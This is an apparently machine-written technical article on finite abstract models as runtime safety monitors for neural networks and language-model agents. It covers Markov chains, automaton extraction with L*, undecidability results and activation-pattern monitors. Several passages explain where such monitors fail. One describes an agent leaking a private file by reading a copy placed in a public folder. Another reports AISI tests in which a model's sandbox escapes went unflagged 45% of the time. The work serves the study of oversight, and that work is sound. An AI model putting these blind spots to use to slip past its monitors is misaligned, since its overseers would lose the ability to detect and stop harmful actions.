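# Finite abstract models of neural networks as runtime safety monitors

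## Finite models, runtime monitors and what soundness means

A runtime monitor is a program that checks another program as it runs, and raises an alarm or intervenes when something goes wrong. For ordinary software, engineers can often list the states the program should be in and write the monitor from that list. They have no such list for a neural network, which is a function with millions or billions of numerical parameters set by training rather than by hand. One approach is to build a much smaller model of the network, with finitely many states, and have the monitor follow that model instead. How much this helps depends on what the smaller model leaves out. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving things about programs, and researchers have tried it on image classifiers, recurrent networks, language models and agents built on language models.

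### How a language model runs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 or more. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The software around the network draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. A page of text takes several hundred rounds. The network accepts only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and in the simplest set-up the oldest token drops out once the window is full.

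A language model turns input tokens into output scores through a stack of layers. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial on monitors for networks that interpret camera images, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) write a network as a chain of functions, each of which takes the vector of numbers produced by the previous layer. The vector after any layer is a hidden state. In a language model, every layer produces one hidden state per token position, and each may hold thousands of numbers. A developer who runs the model can record all of these hidden states, but a customer who uses it over the internet usually gets only the text.

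An agent is a language model connected to tools. Some of the tokens it generates spell out a command, such as one to read a file or send an email. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues generating.

### What a monitor does

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes a monitor as a device that takes in the events of a run and returns a verdict on whether the run satisfies or violates a formally stated property. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) adds two conditions that most definitions share. The monitor must base its verdict on a finite part of the run, and it cannot retract that verdict.

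These conditions are restrictive. Take the property "the agent never emails a private file". A monitor can report a violation after one bad email, but it can never report that the agent has satisfied the property, because the next email might be a bad one. For "the agent eventually finishes its task", a monitor can report success once the agent finishes, but it can never report a violation, because however long the log is, the agent might still finish later. Aceto and colleagues prove that, where runs may be finite or infinite, a monitor that is always right and always reaches a verdict exists only for trivial properties, which are those that every run satisfies or no run satisfies.

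A verdict reached after an AI agent has acted often comes too late to prevent harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitors that block an agent's actions before they cause harm. The monitor is now commonly a second language model, which reviews the agent's tool calls, its written reasoning or both. A second language model can handle situations nobody foresaw, but proving anything about it is about as hard as proving it about the agent. A finite model is cruder, but small enough to analyse completely.

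### Automata, Markov chains and the abstraction function

The simplest finite model is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has finitely many states and a table that gives one next state for each combination of current state and input symbol, so running it takes one table lookup per event. Suppose the rule is that an agent must send no email after reading a private file. Reading a private file takes the automaton from "clean" to "exposed", and sending an email from "exposed" takes it to "violated". No event leads out of "violated", by design, so that the verdict is final. Automata in general can switch between accepting and rejecting as more symbols arrive, so Aceto and colleagues do not count a plain finite automaton as a monitor.

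A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) replaces the single next state with fixed probabilities of moving to each state. What makes the chain easy to handle is the Markov assumption, that the current state alone fixes those probabilities and the route by which the system got there adds nothing:

P(next = y | now = x, and everything earlier) = P(next = y | now = x).

If some states are unsafe, we can calculate the reachability probability r(x), the chance of ever entering an unsafe state when starting from state x. It is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 if no path from x leads to an unsafe state. For every other state, r(x) is the average of r over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one linear equation per state, and a computer can easily solve thousands of them together. The monitor stores the solutions, tracks the current state and raises an alarm when r exceeds a chosen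 threshold.

An abstraction function connects the small model to the real system by assigning every real state to one of finitely many abstract states. Cheng and colleagues describe one of the simplest. It takes one layer, writes 1 for each neuron whose output exceeds a threshold and 0 for each of the others, and uses the string of bits as the abstract state. Two photographs that switch on the same neurons in that layer get the same abstract state, even if they differ in other ways. The number of abstract states can still be very large, since a layer of 100 neurons allows 2^100 strings, or about 10^30.

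### Why being finite is not enough

A language model can be turned into a finite model without approximation, even though the network computes with continuous numbers. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens is exactly equivalent to a finite Markov chain. Each state is a sequence of at most K tokens. Each step appends one token, with the probability that the model gives it, and drops the first token if the sequence was already K tokens long.

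With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 01 the chain can go to 010 or 011, and from 010 to 100 or 101. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model of this size and obtained its 14-by-14 transition table by prompting it with every possible sequence. Only two entries in each row can be nonzero, which makes 28 of the 196 entries in the table. The Markov assumption holds by construction because the state contains the network's entire input.

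A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens has about 50,000^1,000 states, or 10^4699. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 10^9632 non-zero transitions, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. No computer can store a table of that size, and no collection of logs could fill in more than a tiny fraction of it. Two long runs almost never pass through the same full window, so the logs contain too few repeated visits to estimate transition probabilities by counting.

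The exact chain gives a correct answer to the safety question, but a monitor cannot use it. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the chain can get from any full window to any other. A model that never stopped generating would therefore eventually write every harmful text that fits in its window, with probability 1. Zekri and colleagues show that the chain settles into a single long-run distribution whatever the prompt. In their toy model, this took about 300 steps at a sampling temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it had not happened after a million steps. (Temperature divides the scores before softmax, so higher values flatten the probabilities.) A monitor has to estimate the chance of harm within the next few hundred tokens from a given prompt, and the long-run distribution cannot provide this because it does not depend on the prompt.

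### Where to take the abstraction

A usable finite model therefore has to sort the network's enormous number of states into a manageable number of groups, using data the monitor can read. That data can be the network's hidden states, its output tokens or, if the network drives an agent, the agent's actions.

Hidden states carry what the network has computed so far, including information that has not yet appeared in the text. But a cluster of similar hidden states has no label, so the builder has to learn from examples which clusters are associated with harm. Internals attract interest now because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

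Output tokens are easier to access, and the model assigns each one a probability. But each step has tens of thousands of possible continuations, and the same harmful content can be worded in countless ways.

An agent's actions form a much smaller vocabulary. The builder can describe the situation with predicates, yes-or-no facts such as "the agent holds write permission", and the monitor can refuse to carry out a command. But a log of actions may look harmless until late. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, gives figures for a monitor that read only actions. The tests used simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can touch. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of the runs, and AISI tested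 a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the 45% measures the model's ability to escape undetected more than its tendency to try. Still, a finite model built on the same log would have the same evidence to work from.

### What merging can lose

Suppose an agent has access to files. It is in state R when it has read only public files, and in state P when it has just read a private one. From R, it next reads a private file with probability 0.2 and otherwise finishes. From P, it leaks the contents with probability 0.1 and otherwise finishes. The risk of a leak is 0.1 from P and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 from R. A monitor that sounds an alarm when this risk exceeds 0.05 stays silent in R and sounds whenever the agent reads a private file. In 1,000 typical runs, it sounds the alarm 200 times, including before all 20 leaks.

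Now suppose the builder puts R and P into one group, perhaps because the hidden states behind them lie close together, and estimates the merged chain from the logs of those 1,000 runs. The agent leaves R 1,000 times and P 200 times, which makes 1,200 departures from the merged state. Of these, 200 are moves from R to P, which now count as loops from the merged state to itself. Another 20 are leaks and the remaining 980 are finishes. The risk r in the merged state has to satisfy

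r = 20/1,200 + (200/1,200) × r,

and the solution is r = 0.02.

| What the agent has done | True risk of a leak | Risk in the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Read only public files (R) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Just read a private file (P) | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The alarm never sounds with a threshold of 0.05, but sounds at the start of every run with a threshold of 0.01. No threshold recovers what the monitor with separate states could do. More data would not help, since a million runs would only make the estimate of 0.02 more precise. The merged chain still passes one natural test perfectly, because it predicts 20 leaks per 1,000 runs and 20 occur. That test measures only the average risk, which merging preserves, and so misses the loss of information about the risk at the moment when an alarm is needed.

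Fidelity is how closely a small model agrees with the system it stands for, and it depends on what is measured. The merged chain matches the system exactly on leaks per run, but its estimate of the risk after a private file is off by a factor of five. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the measure and the set of inputs used.

Merging states is harmless exactly when the chain is lumpable for that grouping, which means that all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each other group. R and P fail this condition because the chance that the next step is a leak is 0 from R and 0.1 from P. *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018) frames the question as whether the merged process is still a Markov chain. Here it is not, because the next step again depends on history. The first departure from the merged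 state never ends in a leak, whereas a departure that follows a loop does so 20 times in 200. A statistical test of the Markov assumption on the logs could detect this dependence.

More sophisticated averaging does not remove the problem. *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (2026) treats chains that also spend a random time in each state, and merges states by weighting each according to the average time the chain stays there. The merged chain preserves the average waiting time and the probabilities of where the system goes next. Yet in a small worked example, the probability of reaching the target is 7/8 from one of the original states and 5/6 from the merged one. The method also requires the original chain's rates, which nobody knows for a large language model.

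### Over-approximation

States can also be merged without averaging them, by building an over-approximation, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If R and P are merged this way, the model has to allow a leak as the next step from the merged state at any time. A monitor built on this model raises an alarm at the start of all 1,000 runs, so it catches the 20 leaks and gives 980 false alarms. The grouping is as coarse as before, but the lost information now causes false alarms instead of missed leaks.

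The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose a program takes a value x between 0 and 1, copies it to y and computes z = x − y. The result is always 0. An analysis that keeps only the range of each variable puts x and y between 0 and 1, and so puts z between −1 and 1. Each step gives the tightest range it can, but the final range is too wide because ranges don't record that x and y are equal. The true value is still inside that range, so if the analysis rules out a dangerous value of z, that value cannot occur.

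### Soundness and accuracy

A monitor is sound, in the program-analysis sense, if it misses no violation of a stated property provided its stated assumptions hold. Over-approximation is a standard way to build such a monitor. Aceto and colleagues instead call a monitor sound if its verdicts are never wrong, and "violation-complete" if it catches every violation. A useless monitor can meet either definition of soundness, the first by always raising the alarm or the second by never giving a verdict, so a claim of soundness should come with a count of false alarms.

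Accuracy is a different sort of claim from soundness because it is measured on a particular set of inputs. A monitor that catches 990 of 1,000 violations in a test set will catch about the same share of new ones if they come from the same source. But someone writing jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, looks for violations the monitor misses and can keep trying until they find one.

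Even without an adversary, inputs drift away from what the test covered. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The classifier gave some digit a probability of at least 0.95 for around 4,000 of these pictures. A monitor that accepted every high-confidence answer would have let all of them through. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the ground truth, such as whether there is a pedestrian in front of the car, is not available at runtime, so a monitor cannot check the network's answer against it.

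Test results can support a formal "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which bounds the error by epsilon with probability at least 1 minus delta over the sampled data. If a monitor catches all of 3,000 violations drawn independently from some source, then with 95% confidence it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 from that source. The guarantee applies only to violations drawn from that source, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

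A sound monitor has no such gap for attackers inside its assumptions, which is the reason to want one. Its value therefore depends on the assumptions and on the property it checks. The automaton that forbids email after a private file is sound if every email and every file access passes through it and the files are labelled correctly. If a second program copies a private file into a public folder, the agent can read the copy and email it while the automaton remains in "clean". A monitor can also be sound only for a property that someone has managed to state. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes among the things monitoring should detect an AI system that "pursues an unsanctioned strategy". That is a reasonable concern, but nobody has turned it into a set of bad states.

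For a small model learned from examples, soundness would also require knowing that the model covers what the network does on untested inputs. Checking this directly is often impossible. For recurrent networks, no algorithm can decide in general whether a network and an automaton agree on every input.

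## Extracting automata from networks by asking queries

To build an automaton that copies a neural network, a researcher can feed the network chosen inputs and record its answers. This works best when the network gives a yes-or-no answer to a string of symbols. Early work used recurrent neural networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and compute a new hidden state from each symbol and the previous hidden state. After the last symbol, a classifier turns the hidden state into "accept" or "reject". A recurrent network is therefore a kind of state machine, but its state is a vector of numbers with an enormous number of possible values.

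The language of a network or an automaton is the set of strings it accepts. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a DFA for an unknown regular language by putting two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

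L* can learn, for example, the language of all strings of a's and b's that never have two b's in a row. It keeps a table with a row for each string it is tracking and a column for each suffix it has tried appending. A cell contains 1 if the row's string followed by the column's suffix is in the language, and 0 otherwise. The table starts with rows for the empty string, a and b, and one column for the empty suffix. All three cells are 1. L* assigns identical rows to the same state, so its first hypothesis is a one-state automaton that accepts every string. The teacher returns the counterexample bb.

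In the one-state automaton, the symbol b leads back to the start, so the empty string and b share a state. But appending b to them gives b, which is in the language, and bb, which is not. L* therefore adds a column for the suffix b. The row for b now differs from the row for the empty string, so b becomes a second state. L* then adds rows for its successors, ba and bb. The row for bb is also new, so bb becomes a third state, and L* adds rows for bba and bbb. Each matches an existing row, which completes the table.

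| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| ba | 1 | 1 |
| bba | 0 | 0 |
| bbb | 0 | 0 |

Each distinct row is a state of the automaton, and a state accepts if its first cell is 1. To find the next state, L* appends the symbol to the state's string and looks up the row for the result. For example, from state b, the symbol a leads to the row for ba, which matches the row for the empty string. The teacher confirms this three-state automaton. The whole run takes membership queries on 11 different strings and two equivalence queries. If b stood for an action that an agent must never take twice in succession, the automaton would be a monitor, and bb would be its "violated" state.

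L* creates a new state only when a suffix shows that it needs one, so it never uses more states than the smallest correct automaton. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) implements L* and proves its properties in Lean, a proof-checking language. It shows that if the language is regular and the teacher gives only genuine counterexamples, L* always stops and its automaton is never too large. For the automaton to be correct, the teacher must also say "yes" only to a correct hypothesis, because a mistaken "yes" ends the learning early and leaves an automaton with too few states. When the teacher is a neural network, nobody knows how to ensure that a "yes" is correct.

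### A recurrent network as the teacher

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) applies L* to trained recurrent networks. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the queried string. An equivalence query would require comparing the network with the hypothesis automaton on infinitely many strings, so the paper replaces that comparison with a search through the network's hidden states.

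The search divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as an abstract state. At first, a single region covers the whole space. The program feeds the network the empty string, then longer and longer strings, and records which region each hidden state falls into. It also runs the same strings through the hypothesis from L*. It continues only from the first hidden state it finds in each region, so the search must end if there are finitely many regions.

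When the search reaches a string that the network and the hypothesis classify differently, the program returns it to L* as a counterexample.

The search can also find that one region corresponds to two different states of the hypothesis. Some suffix must then be accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. The program appends this suffix to the strings that led into the region and runs the network on the results. If the network and the hypothesis give different outputs for any of these strings, that string is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the region contains hidden states from which the network gives different outputs after the same suffix, and the program splits the region and restarts the search. It makes the split by training a support-vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Each such split adds exactly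 one region, however many numbers the hidden state contains.

The search can stop too early if it starts with only one region. For the language without bb, the program would check only the empty string, a and b, find no disagreement, and accept the one-state automaton. Weiss and colleagues therefore supply one accepted string and one rejected string in advance. If the rejected string is bb, L* moves on to its three-state hypothesis, in which the empty string and b lead to different states, though both are still in the same region. The suffix b separates those two states, because the network accepts b and rejects bb. This matches the hypothesis, so the program splits the region. Weiss and colleagues make this first split especially fine by cutting along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most.

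Because the program checks every counterexample against the network, the extracted automaton is never more complicated than the network's language. A large automaton is therefore evidence that the network does something complicated, not a side effect of badly chosen regions.

### What the extraction found

The Tomita languages are a standard benchmark of seven regular languages over two symbols, whose automata have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on each and recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds every time. They then trained 54 networks on random regular languages whose automata have five or ten states, and gave each extraction 30 seconds. In 36 cases, the search ended with exactly the language the network had been trained on. For GRUs, a common type of recurrent network, the extracted automata agreed with the network on an average of at least 99.8%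 of random 1,000-symbol strings, even when time ran out. In one run on an LSTM, another common type, the search wrongly accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language. L* cannot correct such an error because it stops once an automaton is accepted.

Three other networks had 100% accuracy on at least 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. None of the extractions converged within the 400-second limit, but each found strings that its network wrongly accepts.

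| What the network was trained to recognise | Symbols | Last automaton | Agreement with network on training strings | A string it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | 8 | 441 states | 100% | [S, |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 31 | 118 states | 100% | aca11 |
| Simple email addresses | 38 | 134 states | Close to chance | 25.net |

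For the digits, L* reached the correct automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the network had learned its task. The search took another 85 seconds to find aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. In the email case, the program found 25.net within seconds of starting that query, but did not produce an automaton that described the network within 400 seconds.

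An automaton extracted from a network reproduces mistakes like these because it describes what the network actually does. That makes it more useful for auditing than for monitoring. Comparing two automata is easy, so an engineer can check the extracted one against a written rule and list the strings on which they differ. But the extracted automaton can also accept strings that the network rejects, or reject strings that the network accepts. Because it is not an over-approximation, the network may still reach a bad state even if the automaton has no path to one.

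Weiss and colleagues state that convergence does not prove equivalence. The search stops when the hypothesis and the regions agree, but both can be wrong about the same strings. For some networks, the search does not stop in a reasonable time and the automaton grows past 30,000 states, so they set limits. An older method, which divides every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals before extraction starts, did worse on the same networks, often producing more than 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds.

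### What is undecidable and what is only hard

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) studies recurrent language models, which give each string a weight instead of a yes or no. Its main result covers networks with one hidden layer, numbers of unlimited precision and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such network and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two are equivalent, meaning that they give the same weight to every string.

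The proof uses the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. An earlier construction stores a program's memory in the digits of a fraction held by a hidden unit, so that a recurrent network can run the program as it reads its input. Marzouk and de la Higuera use it to build a network that gives a string of n a's the weight 1/2^(n+1) while the program is running, and a different weight once it has stopped. A one-state automaton gives every such string the weight 1/2^(n+1). The network and the automaton are equivalent exactly when the program never stops, so a method that always decided equivalence would also solve the halting problem.

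Their other results cover weaker questions and different networks.

| Question | Networks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the network and the automaton give every string the same weight? | ReLU, unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Does any string in a given regular language get a weight above a threshold? | ReLU, unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Do they give the same weight to every string up to a given length? | ReLU, unlimited precision | EXP-hard |
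| Do the two weights for some string differ by more than c? | Any computable activation function, if the weights form a probability distribution | Decidable |
| Does this happen for some string up to a given length? | The same, and also LSTMs, GRUs and networks of finite precision | NP-hard |

(EXP-hard problems need exponential time in the worst case. For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a method that avoids it.)

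The second question in the table is close to one a safety engineer would ask. For example, if the regular language is all strings that contain a banned phrase, the question is whether the network gives any of them a substantial probability.

The decidable case has limited practical use. The algorithm lists strings until their total probability is at least 1 − c under both models. Every other string then has a probability of at most c under each model, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than c. But a page of text has a tiny probability under any language model because so many other pages are possible. With any practical value of c, the comparison would leave out nearly everything the model writes.

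These are worst-case results, proved with networks built to be difficult. A particular trained network may be easy, as the Tomita networks were. The undecidability results also assume unlimited precision. A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a real recurrent network, like a language model with a fixed context window, is finite but far too large to tabulate. For example, 100 hidden numbers of 32 bits each allow 2^3,200 states, or about 10^963. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence is still undecidable for the smooth activation functions that LSTMs and GRUs use. They also leave open the question of comparing a DFA with the set of strings whose weight passes a threshold, which is closer to what Weiss and colleagues need.

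A statistical guarantee is still possible. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, Da Silva and Yovine (2026) answer the i-th equivalence query by testing (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2) random inputs. If they find no disagreement, they accept the hypothesis. Over the whole run, the chance of accepting a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn the same way is at most δ. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the first query needs only 74 inputs.

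Like any PAC guarantee, this one covers only inputs from the sampled source, which can omit many others. Weiss and colleagues compared their search with random sampling on networks trained to recognise balanced brackets among letters. Random strings rarely contain deep nesting, so the automata learned by sampling handled brackets only to depth 2 or 3, while those learned by the search handled them to depth 8. Unlike sampling, the search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepts.

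### From recurrent networks to transformers

Current language models are transformers, which have no hidden state that they update symbol by symbol. When a transformer computes its output at one position, attention can draw directly on every earlier position. To apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to a transformer, one first has to decide what counts as a state.

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained BERT, a transformer that classifies whole strings, on 16 regular languages. They then trained a recurrent network to copy both BERT's classifications and the internal vector from which BERT computes them, and ran the extraction on the recurrent network instead of on BERT. For eight of the languages, the resulting automaton agreed with BERT on every test string. For four of the five languages that BERT had failed to learn, agreement was between 69%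 and 76%.

The fifth was Parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings, even though the recurrent network it was extracted from agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%. This may be because the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer. It would then score about 50% on balanced data, as it did, and a trivial automaton would match it. A high agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how varied the network's answers are.

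When the transformer learned a language poorly, the automata had around 30 states, though the correct ones usually have fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer memorises sequences instead of learning the rule. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that such an automaton describes the recurrent network that copies the transformer. Some of the 30 states may come from copying errors, which the experiment cannot separate from the transformer's own behaviour. The objection seems fair, since Zhang and colleagues' figures show the copy failing on the same languages.

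Adriaensen and Maene drop the recurrent network. They run the transformer on each string from the beginning and use the vector just before its output layer as the state. They also extract Moore machines, automata whose states can carry any label, not just "accept" or "reject". They tested three single-layer transformers on each of seven languages of 0s and 1s and recovered the intended machine in 19 of 21 runs, nearly always in less than a third of a second.

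Two of those 19 runs were on Parity, and they show that the search can converge on a machine that doesn't match the network on longer strings. The transformers had learned Parity for strings shorter than the 32 symbols they were trained on, and failed beyond that. The search checked only short strings, so in both runs it returned the correct two-state machine for Parity. Near the end of 100-symbol strings, the machines from the three Parity runs predicted the transformer's output 49.6% of the time on average, which is no better than chance. A monitor built on such a machine would match the network for the first part of a long input and then stop matching it without any warning.

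In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on accepted strings. These strings never pass through a "garbage state", which is a state from which no continuation can lead to acceptance, like the state bb in the example above or the "violated" state of a monitor. For three of the languages, the extracted machines were typically the intended ones without the garbage state. This matters for safety because a network trained only on good behaviour may have no internal state that corresponds to a violation, and extraction cannot recover a state that the network does not represent.

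The choice of queries can also hide bad behaviour. Da Silva and Yovine work with grammars for nested structures such as brackets, which no DFA can follow to unlimited depth. An earlier method for learning these grammars queries the network only on well-formed strings and assumes that it rejects all others. On a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, that method stopped after 136 queries with exactly the right grammar. When Da Silva and Yovine also queried the transformer on unbalanced strings, it accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 they tried, and the automaton describing its behaviour grew from 2 states to 53. The strings that the earlier method skipped are the most important ones for a monitor meant to catch malformed or hostile inputs.

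### The alphabet problem

The experiments described here all used small alphabets, with at most 38 symbols. A DFA with 1,000 states whose alphabet is a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs 50 million transitions.

A table of 50 million entries is easy to store but harder to fill in, because L* has to determine where each transition leads. To tell 1,000 states apart, it needs at least 10 suffixes, since 9 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 states, and it may need as many as 999. Each transition needs an answer for each suffix, so L* needs between 500 million and 50 billion membership queries. At 1,000 queries per second, that would take between about six days and a year and a half. The upper figure of 50 billion queries fits the general bound in *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025), where the main term is the alphabet size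 times the square of the number of states.

Even this assumes that 1,000 states are enough and that someone can answer the equivalence queries. The network for JSON lists had been trained on one simple rule, yet it needed 441 states with an alphabet of 8 symbols. Extraction time can also rise quickly with the size of the alphabet. For Weiss and colleagues' random five-state languages, extraction over three letters took between 2 and 12 seconds on average, depending on the type and size of network. Over five letters, 10 of 18 runs hit the 30-second limit.

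*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to language models by treating next-symbol probabilities as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. The resulting automaton has probabilities on its transitions, but it still needs transitions for each symbol.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) instead converts a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, which adds up numerical weights over all paths that a string can take. The method fills a matrix with the model's output for every pair of a beginning and an ending up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two, there are about 2.5 billion beginnings and as many endings, so the matrix would have about 6 × 10^18 entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix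 grows exponentially with length, and they have not run the method on a real transformer. The conversion is also difficult to use for monitoring because it rewrites attention as a running sum that depends on the latest token, so the monitor would have to restart the sum from the beginning at each new token.

The practical solution is to use fewer symbols. L* has done well on communication protocols, which have a limited number of message types. Mascherbauer and Aichernig cite learned models that revealed security flaws in software for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applies automaton learning to language models whose output is constrained, and a constraint that permits only a few tokens at each step keeps the alphabet small. Other researchers estimate a Markov chain over groups of hidden states instead of learning exact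 transitions. An agent's tool calls form an even smaller alphabet, so with 20 kinds of action, an automaton with 1,000 states needs only 20,000 transitions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds state machines from agents' logs, without queries.

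## Boxes and on-off patterns around an image classifier's activations

An image classifier processes each image independently, so its monitor needs only a record of the abstract states the network reached on its training images, without transitions between them. The monitor raises an alarm when a new image produces a state that is not in the record. It therefore detects unfamiliar inputs, which improves safety only to the extent that the network makes its mistakes on such inputs.

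### Storing on-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from strings of bits that show which neurons in a layer are on. They chose a ReLU layer close to the output and counted a neuron as on if its value was above zero. After training the network, they ran the training images through it again and stored the pattern of each correctly classified image in a set for its class. At runtime, the monitor warns if a new image's pattern is not in the set for the predicted class.

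Suppose the layer has four neurons and the training images of stop signs produced the patterns 1100, 1101 and 0101. If the network labels a new image a stop sign but the image produces the pattern 1111, the monitor issues a warning.

Requiring an exact match is strict, because an ordinary new photograph of a stop sign may well differ from every old one in at least one neuron. The monitor can therefore also accept patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. If 1101 is stored, a monitor with an allowed distance of 1 also accepts 1111, which differs from it in one position.

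| Allowed distance | Patterns accepted, out of 16 | Patterns that cause a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | The other 13 |
| 1 | 10 | 0000, 0010, 0011, 0110, 1010, 1011 |
| 2 | 15 | 0010 |

With four neurons, a distance of 2 makes the monitor almost useless, but a real layer has more neurons. With 40, each stored pattern has only 820 others within distance 2, out of about 10^12 possible patterns.

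The monitor stores each set in a binary decision diagram (BDD), a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about single neurons that ends in "present" or "absent". The diagram stays small because it skips questions that make no difference and merges branches that continue in the same way. For the three stop-sign patterns, four questions are enough if they cover neurons 2, 3, 1 and 4 in that order. If neuron 2 is off or neuron 3 is on, the pattern is absent. Otherwise, the pattern is present if neuron 1 is on, and if neuron 1 is off, the answer depends on neuron 4. Numerical order takes six questions, because those about neurons 2 and 3 appear on both branches after neuron 1. Finding the best order is NP-complete, as Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial, so software uses rules of thumb.

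Looking up a pattern takes at most one check per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. To increase the allowed distance by 1, the program makes one copy of the diagram per neuron, each ignoring a different neuron, and merges the copies. Starting from 1100, this gives –100, 1–00, 11–0 and 110–, where the dash stands for either 0 or 1.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested the monitor on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset. For the digits, they monitored all 40 neurons of a layer. For the traffic signs, they monitored only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons, chosen for their influence on that class's output.

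| Images | Allowed distance | Images that caused a warning | Warnings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

As the allowed distance grows, the monitor gives fewer warnings, and each is more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor also misses more errors. The digit network misclassified 119 of 10,000 test images (1.19%). With an allowed distance of 0, the monitor gave 766 warnings and caught 82 of those errors. With a distance of 2, it gave 60 warnings, caught 19 errors and missed the other 100.

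The tradeoff looks much better for stop signs, but the sample seems to be tiny. The percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images, on which warnings fell from 79 to 11 while errors caught fell only from 8 to 6. The 54.54% would then mean that six of the eleven warnings caught actual errors.

### Boxes

A single bit cannot distinguish a neuron that is slightly on from one with a value far above anything seen in training. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) therefore store ranges of values. For each class, they collect the layer's activation vectors on correctly classified training images and group nearby vectors using k-means clustering. For each group, they record the lowest and highest value of every neuron, which defines a box. The monitor accepts a prediction if the new input's vector lies in any box for the predicted class.

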